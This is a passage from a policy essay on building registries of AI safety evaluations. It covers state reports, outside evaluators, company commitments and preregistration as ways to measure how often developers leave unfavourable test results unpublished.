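A registry for AI evaluations would have to record each test before the developer knew the result. Otherwise, unfavourable tests could be missing from both the registry and the published record. The entries could be short. *Publication bias adjustment in network meta-analysis* (2024) notes that medical registries are inconsistent but commonly record the planned sample size, which is enough for the method above. For AI, the name of the test, the model version and the planned number of questions might suffice.

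California already collects some information of this kind. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, through Cal OES's confidential portal. If the summaries listed each assessment separately, an official could match them against public system cards. If a developer had submitted 12 assessments and published 3 of them, 9 would be unpublished and the publication rate would be 25%.

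That rate would apply only to assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the public could not check it. One summary can cover several assessments, and each assessment can draw on many tests. Developers write the summaries after they have the results, so they could omit or combine unfavourable results. The state's files would therefore give a minimum number of assessments but would not list every test.

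Outside evaluators keep records that developers do not control. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a Chinese research institute, tested 15 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu in 2025 but reported most results anonymously. An analyst could use the anonymous results to estimate how common a given problem is among these models. Without names, though, nobody outside CAICT can check whether a developer published its own results for the models that did badly.

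CAISI, a US government centre, names the AI models it tests. It found that the safeguards of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of US models, but that GLM-5.2 might resist some attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI could supply the replications that Andrews and Kasy's method needs if it repeated developers' published tests on the same model versions. But it assessed GLM-5.2 with its own set of evaluations, so a difference from a developer's result could come from the test instead of from selective publication.

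Public commitments to run tests could also serve as a partial registry if they named the tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to evaluations that indicate whether a model has reached a capability threshold in one of its "Tracked Categories". That commitment identifies areas of risk, not individual tests. If a company promised to evaluate four models in three categories each and published results for nine of the 12 combinations, an analyst could tell that a quarter of the promised results were missing, but not how many tests were behind each combination.

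Companies can also change their commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five large developers had published fuller safety frameworks, though these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the same report found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. If a developer drops a promised test, the share of promised results that it publishes can rise even if it publishes nothing new.

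Collections of published results do not solve the problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for documenting evaluations, draws on a community repository that does not cover all public results. It could help an analyst find published evaluations and remove duplicates, but it does not list the tests that developers decided not to publish.

The most direct solution is for developers to register tests before running them, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* says this almost never happens in AI safety evaluation. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that conferences and journals encourage or require preregistration, and that reviewers ask how many configurations researchers tried. Those rules would apply to academic papers but not to most system cards, because companies publish those themselves.

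A shared testing platform has a record of every submission. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish all scores, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once. If platforms for safety tests also published every score, anyone could count the evaluations on them without estimating a publication probability. The count would still miss tests that developers ran on their own computers, and finding those would require an audit.
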